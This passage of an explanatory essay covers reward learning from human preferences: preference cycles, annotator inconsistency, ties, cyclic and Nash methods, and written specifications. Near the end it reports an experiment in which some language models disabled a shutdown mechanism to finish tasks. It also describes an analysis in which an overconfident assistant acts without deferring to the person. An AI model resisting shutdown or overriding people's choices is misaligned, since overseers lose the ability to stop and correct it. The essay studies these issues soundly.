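Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024), in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, set out the steps. Let $r(x, y)$ be the reward for response $y$ to prompt $x$. For each comparison in which an annotator chose $y_w$ over $y_l$, the loss is

$$-\ln \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}.$$

The loss is small when the chosen response is far ahead, and the fit minimises the average over all comparisons. Developers then train the language model to earn a high reward without moving too far from the original model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The best compromise produces each response with a probability proportional to

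$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x, y)/\beta},$$

where a larger β keeps the model closer to the original.

Suppose 60 per cent of annotators prefer one response to another, and the original model produces both equally often. The reward gap is ln(0.60/0.40), or about 0.41. If β is 0.1, the value Liu and colleagues use in their training, the new model produces the favoured response about 58 times as often as the other.

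The reward model also inherits the score model's assumptions that preferences are complete and transitive.

### What happens to a cycle

Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether her business plan is sound. Response A is blunt, B is tactful but long, and C is short and vague. The data contain one comparison of each pair. A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A.

The three reward gaps around this loop must add up to zero, and the total loss is lowest when they are equal, so all three are zero and A, B and C get the same score. As with any score model, the result is the same as if annotators were indifferent and split evenly. The average loss is also the same, at ln 2, or about 0.69 per comparison.

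Equal rewards cancel out of the formula for the trained model, so it gives A, B and C in the same proportions as the original model. If the original model gave the vague answer 70 per cent of the time, the trained model will too, even if most annotators have strong reasons to object to that answer.

A real reward model also learns from other prompts, so it may break the tie by following a general tendency, such as scoring longer answers higher. If each prompt comes with only two responses, the data can't contain a cycle among responses to the same prompt, even if annotators would have produced one given more responses to compare.

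### Three annotators or one?

The three comparisons could have come from three people who each apply one principle. An annotator who cares about honesty ranks the responses A, B, C from best to worst. One who cares about kindness ranks them B, C, A, and one who cares about brevity ranks them C, A, B. If the first compares A with B, the second B with C, and the third C with A, their answers form the cycle even though each person's ranking is consistent. A single annotator who chooses whichever response more principles favor, as the food charity's board member did, would give the same three answers.

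Majority cycles can be common even if each person ranks the options consistently. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) simulated populations with different mixtures of the six possible rankings of three responses, and about 6 per cent of the mixtures produced a majority cycle. Under the paper's assumptions about how rankings vary, the probability of at least one cycle approaches one as the number of responses grows, and a language model can write an enormous number of responses to any prompt.

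Collecting more labels per pair helps only a little. Suppose 40 per cent of annotators judge by honesty, 35 per cent by kindness and 25 per cent by brevity. Then 65 per cent prefer A to B, 75 per cent prefer B to C, and 60 per cent prefer C to A. These shares add up to 2, the most that any mixture of consistent rankings allows. A higher total would show that some answers don't come from rankings. But a single annotator who usually chooses the option that more of the three principles favour, and departs from that choice a third of the time, also produces a total of 2.

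To tell the cases apart in general, developers have to show the same annotator all three pairs more than once. The honesty judge will keep choosing A over C, apart from mistakes, while the person who counts principles will keep producing the cycle.

*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) studies a similar problem in language models' own choices. Pooled choices can form a cycle when a language model sometimes follows one ranking and sometimes another, and the paper's mixture model recovers both rankings. Developers could also fit a mixture model to human annotators' choices, but unless they recorded who gave each answer, they would not know whether two rankings came from two groups of people or from one person on different days.

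Disagreement between people raises questions of fairness, such as whose view should count and whether a minority should always lose. Researchers on pluralistic alignment, which aims to make AI systems reflect a range of values, have proposed personal reward models and models that predict the whole distribution of opinion. Social choice theory offers ways to combine people's rankings, within the limits of Arrow's theorem. Flanigan and Si cite a result by Ge and colleagues (2026) that sparse pairwise comparisons don't give a developer enough information about a population to take inequality into account.

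None of this resolves a conflict within one annotator, because a personal reward model would still turn her three principles into one number. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that developers should check whether annotators have stable preferences before personalising anything.

### Do annotators agree with themselves?

There is little evidence on how consistently people judge AI outputs, because the most widely used datasets rarely include two ratings of the same output by the same person. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how a model should use its memory of the user, ten participants repeated 75 comparisons between chatbot responses after three days. They preferred the same response both times in 68 per cent of cases. The figure was 74 per cent when they had first called one response much better, and 59 per cent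 when they had called it slightly better.

If a person gives her usual answer with a fixed probability, an agreement rate of 68 per cent implies that this probability is 80 per cent. The corresponding figure for the hard kidney pairs was about 86 per cent. But with only 75 comparisons, the margin of error on the agreement rate is at least 10 percentage points either way. The researchers responded by testing their models only on the "much better" comparisons. This gives cleaner labels but removes the hard cases where conflict is most likely.

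Ghafouri and colleagues studied scores from 0 to 100 instead of pairwise choices. In the PRISM dataset, they found 44 cases in which an annotator had scored an identical exchange at least 15 points apart. They attributed 25 of these to annotators having no real preference. One annotator, for example, gave the same reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100. They attributed another 14 to preferences formed on the spot. For example, one person gave scores of 87 and 54 to the same neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, and may have seen it as balanced on one occasion and evasive on the other.

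The first explanation resembles indifference, and the second resembles a conflict between two standards. But the classification depends heavily on what the exchanges were about, so it is weak evidence of what the annotators were thinking.

In a second dataset, PluriHarms, annotators scored how harmful various requests were. Ghafouri and colleagues compared three pairs of requests that had the same meaning but different wording. The same person's two scores were within 15 points of each other in 71 per cent of cases, but more than 30 points apart in 17 per cent. The more consistent half of annotators gave harm scores about 13 points higher on average. Removing the less consistent annotators changed the majority verdict on 18.6 per cent of prompts.

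The remaining verdicts were not necessarily better. Someone who scores nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent, which could explain part of the link. Filtering may also remove people who see more than one side of a question. Ghafouri and colleagues say it is still an open question whether such filtering improves reward models.

These studies measure changed answers, so they can't show how often an annotator's preferences form a cycle.

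### Recording ties

People comparing answers from two language models often decline to choose between them. In the votes analysed in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026), 18.7 per cent were ties and another 17.0 per cent said that both answers were bad. On Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote on such pairs, ties are more common when the two models are closely matched. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) reports a median tie rate of 21.1 per cent for models with nearly equal records.

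Many of these ties look like indifference. In *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (2025), a language model rated the difficulty and subjectivity of 3,000 queries from the same website, now called LMArena. Draws were 1.37 times as likely on the easiest queries and 1.35 times as likely on the most objective ones, probably because both models got the answer right. The most subjective queries, where one might expect the most conflict, produced fewer draws. But visitors had no way to say they were torn, so those who were may have picked a side anyway.

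How developers count votes with no winner also matters. *CoArena* (2026), which ranks AI agents, gives each side half a win for a tie and also when a judge finds both results unacceptable. This is reasonable for a ranking, but in a reward model it would give two excellent answers the same relative scores as two dangerous ones.

Liu and colleagues instead use the Rao-Kupper model, in which a parameter θ sets how readily people declare a tie. They prove that if annotators toss a coin whenever they would have declared a tie, an ordinary reward model underestimates how strongly people prefer one response. If the true gap is $\Delta r^*$, the learned gap is

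$$\Delta \hat r = \Delta r^* + \ln\!\left(\frac{2\theta + (1+\theta^2)\,e^{-\Delta r^*}}{1+\theta^2+2\theta\, e^{-\Delta r^*}}\right).$$

For example, let θ be 5 and the true gap be 1. Annotators who are allowed to declare a tie do so 58 per cent of the time, choose the better response 35 per cent of the time and choose the worse one 7 per cent of the time. If they must pick a response, the split becomes 64 to 36 in favour of the better one, and the learned gap is 0.58. The better response still scores higher, but training pushes the language model less strongly towards it.

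The researchers used the formula to correct the training of a small language model on an ordinary dataset without ties. Its accuracy in predicting which response people preferred rose from 53 to 60 per cent. With a larger model, one AI judge favoured the corrected version in 56 per cent of the comparisons it decided, and another did so in 54 per cent. These gains may be somewhat inflated, because the researchers used test results to choose the best value of θ.

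They had no human data with ties, so they asked two language models to label ties in a set of more than 160,000 pairs. One found 847 ties and the other 3,553, which is at most about 2 per cent of the pairs. People declare ties far more often on voting websites, though the material there is different. The coin-toss assumption is also doubtful, because the kidney study by McElfresh and colleagues suggested that undecided people lean towards the more popular option when they have to choose. If annotators do the same, the correction is too large.

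### Models that allow cycles

A reward model can represent a cycle if it scores pairs of responses instead of single responses. A simple version gives each response two numbers, $a$ and $b$, and measures the preference for $y$ over $y'$ by

$$a_y b_{y'} - b_y a_{y'}.$$

We can picture the responses as points on a circle, where each beats any other less than half a turn anticlockwise from it. Three evenly spaced points then form a cycle.

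*Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) tested models of this kind on constructed data. The researchers took responses that already had separate ratings for qualities such as honesty and helpfulness, and arranged three of them in a cycle, so that each beat the next on a different quality. In some tests they added a fourth response that beat all three. The models first learned that the fourth response was best. At that point they were 75 per cent accurate, because they got the three pairs containing it right and were at chance on the other three. They then learned the cycle and reached 100 per cent.

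A version with only two numbers per response failed to learn the cycle. This may be because a response that beats three others must have all three within the same half-turn of the circle, and points within a half-turn form a ranking, not a cycle. The paper's own model avoids this problem by separating the transitive part of a preference from the cyclic part, and it learned faster and more accurately. The researchers built the cycles themselves, so the experiment shows that models can learn cycles but not that annotators produce them.

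*Beyond Arrow* (2026) shows how easily several criteria can produce cycles. It compared language models by majority vote among three measures, such as accuracy, speed and length of output, and found at least one cycle in 51 of the 57 subjects of a standard test. But it tried 20 sets of three measures for each subject, so this figure doesn't estimate how often a typical comparison is cyclic.

If a preference model allows cycles, there may be no best response to train towards. Nash learning from human feedback instead sets up a game between two language models, in which each is trained to produce responses that annotators prefer to the other's. In equilibrium, no rival model's responses can be preferred more than half the time. The table applies this method to the annotators who judge by honesty (40 per cent), kindness (35 per cent) and brevity (25 per cent). Its reward model results assume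 equal numbers of comparisons for each pair, a β of 0.1 and an original model that produces the three responses equally often.

| Response | Trained with a reward model | Nash equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| A: blunt | 33% | 50% |
| B: tactful and long | 65% | 20% |
| C: short and vague | 2% | 30% |

The reward model ranks B first because B wins the largest share of its comparisons overall, even though 65 per cent of annotators prefer A to B. A model that always gave the blunt answer would beat the reward-trained model 59 per cent of the time. No model beats the equilibrium more than half the time, but the equilibrium chooses its answer at random, so two users with the same question may get very different advice.

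Neither method represents abstention. Even a model that allows cyclic preferences assigns the two responses in each pair probabilities that sum to 100 per cent, and it predicts 50–50 both when annotators are indifferent and when they are torn.

### Several scores for one person

Benavoli and colleagues propose letting annotators select both options when they can't compare them. A program then learns several utility functions for one person and rejects an option only if another is better on all of them. This represents incomparable options directly, but not cycles among clear preferences, because each utility function ranks the options.

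The paper is mainly concerned with what an AI system does after learning from forced choices. In the game it analyses, an assistant can carry out a plan, keep things as they are or let a person decide. Suppose the assistant is certain that its plan is worth 1.0 to the person and the current situation 0.8, but expects her to pick the better option only 80 per cent of the time. Letting her decide is worth 0.8 × 1.0 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.96 on average, less than the plan's 1.0, so the assistant acts without asking.

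An AI assistant may be wrong about why a person's answers vary, since forced choices between options she can't compare make even a rational person look error-prone. Benavoli and colleagues prove that, in that case, an assistant that treats its estimates as certain will never defer to her. In 1,000 simulations with 30 noisy choices each, a system that made a single best guess about the person's preferences never calculated that deferring was best.

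If a rational person can report that options are incomparable, no other action is better for the assistant than deferring to her. But deferring may only be incomparable with acting, so the designer still needs a rule that makes the assistant ask. Learning several functions also takes more data, so the assistant will be less certain and will probably ask more often.

| Method | What it can represent | What it leaves out |
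|---|---|---|
| Reward model with ties | Indifference, and the strength of preferences more accurately | Conflict as distinct from indifference, and cycles |
| Model that allows cycles | Cycles in pooled or individual answers | Abstention, and whose cycle it is |
| Nash learning | What to produce when no response beats all others | Abstention |
| Several utility functions | Options a person can't compare | Cycles among clear preferences |

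### Writing the principles down

Developers can also state principles in words. In Constitutional AI, a language model criticises and revises its own answers according to a written list of principles, and OpenAI publishes a similar document called the Model Spec. A written principle can apply to the decision rule as a whole, for instance by requiring the same help for users of every religion, a requirement that no comparison of two answers to one prompt could express.

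But written principles can also conflict. Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*, points out that an instruction to be helpful and harmless states the conflict without resolving it. Training must still produce some balance between the two. He considers this balance worse than an explicit weighting because even the designers can't see it.

Ranking the principles in advance doesn't guarantee that a model will follow the ranking. Benavoli and colleagues describe an experiment by Schlatter and colleagues, who gave language models a series of tasks and warned them that starting the next one would lead to a shutdown. Some models, including Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes disabled the shutdown mechanism to finish the work. Most models resisted more often when the instruction to allow shutdown was in the system prompt, which normally takes precedence over the user's messages. Newer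 models may behave differently.

Benavoli and colleagues would give a shutdown command strict priority in the system's preferences, so that no amount of success on a task could outweigh it. Strict priority suits a command this clear but works badly for vaguer principles. If "do not kill" always came first, a robot might refuse to drive to a café, because every car journey carries some risk of a fatal accident.

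In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) think that preferences and plain text both lack a structure for the reasons behind a value. Someone might care about her health because she wants to be there for her children, and knowing this would help to show what she would give up for her health. They want AI systems to represent such connections explicitly, but acknowledge that the approach is still mostly theoretical.

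### Do incommensurable values defeat every fixed specification?

Spizzirri makes a much stronger claim about conflicts between values. He follows the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, who held that values such as liberty and equality often have no common measure. On this view, better data will never reveal the right weights for such values because no such weights exist. Spizzirri concludes that no consistent formal description can capture human values completely. He combines this with arguments that facts about what people choose can't establish what they ought to choose, and that AI systems will change the world for which developers wrote the specification.

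One reply is that a specification can include an incomplete ranking. A system that followed the board member's incomplete ranking of the charity's rules would never choose C and would not need to invent an exchange rate between her principles.

Spizzirri accepts that an incomplete ranking can represent plural values, but says it only postpones the problem, because the system must eventually pick one of the remaining options. Using weights requires a common measure after all, picking arbitrarily means the system can no longer be called aligned, and asking a person every time would take too much work.

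If neither A nor B is better, a system that picks B has not missed a better option, and a person in the same position would also have to choose. The objection to arbitrary choice is therefore not convincing. People may still object to how the system chose, but that is no reason to think the ranking failed.

The more weightings the specification allows, the more pairs people would have to decide themselves. The board member's two weightings would settle about 89 per cent of pairs of pantries. If she allowed every possible weighting of three unrelated principles, the specification would settle only the quarter of pairs in which one option is better on all three. With ten such principles, the share would fall to 0.2 per cent. A partial ranking is therefore useful only after people have ruled out many weightings.

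Allowing incomplete rankings also doesn't address the argument about a changing world. Spizzirri gives the example of "transparency", which developers might define as giving clear explanations. Once a model can write clear explanations that don't match how it reached its answer, meeting that definition no longer gives people what they wanted. This is a good argument for revising specifications, but Spizzirri thinks scheduled revisions are not enough because the system works towards a fixed target between them. He wants its values to develop continuously through interaction. He acknowledges that whether anyone can build such a system is an open question. He also grants that a fixed specification is often adequate for a limited tool that people monitor, which would include a program for allocating food.

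### From kidneys to chatbots

Flanigan and Si developed their examples for simple allocation tasks, where one can easily describe what a rule does in every case. They argue that their results also apply to language models, because the results concern the information in a comparison, not the difficulty of training the system. This is true of the mathematical results if their assumptions hold. A forced choice hides indecision whatever the options are, and an annotator who sees one prompt can't judge whether a chatbot treats similar users alike.

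The numerical results are less likely to carry over. The simulations of losses from forced choices used five candidates with five known features, while a reward model has to find the relevant features of a text itself. Each participant in the kidney studies answered dozens or hundreds of similar questions, whereas annotators for language models judge responses to very different prompts. Many of those judgments are also easier than choosing between two patients. Ghafouri and colleagues expect preferences to be stable when one response is clearly better, and see questions about values as the main problem.

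A language model also has options that a kidney exchange lacks. A kidney can go to only one patient, but a chatbot can set out both sides, give an answer that is honest and tactful, or ask users what kind of answer they want. If annotators are torn between a blunt response and a gentle one, the developer can ask them to write a third. When the conflict is about whether to give dangerous information at all, there may be no compromise, in which case the model's answer will favour one principle over the other.
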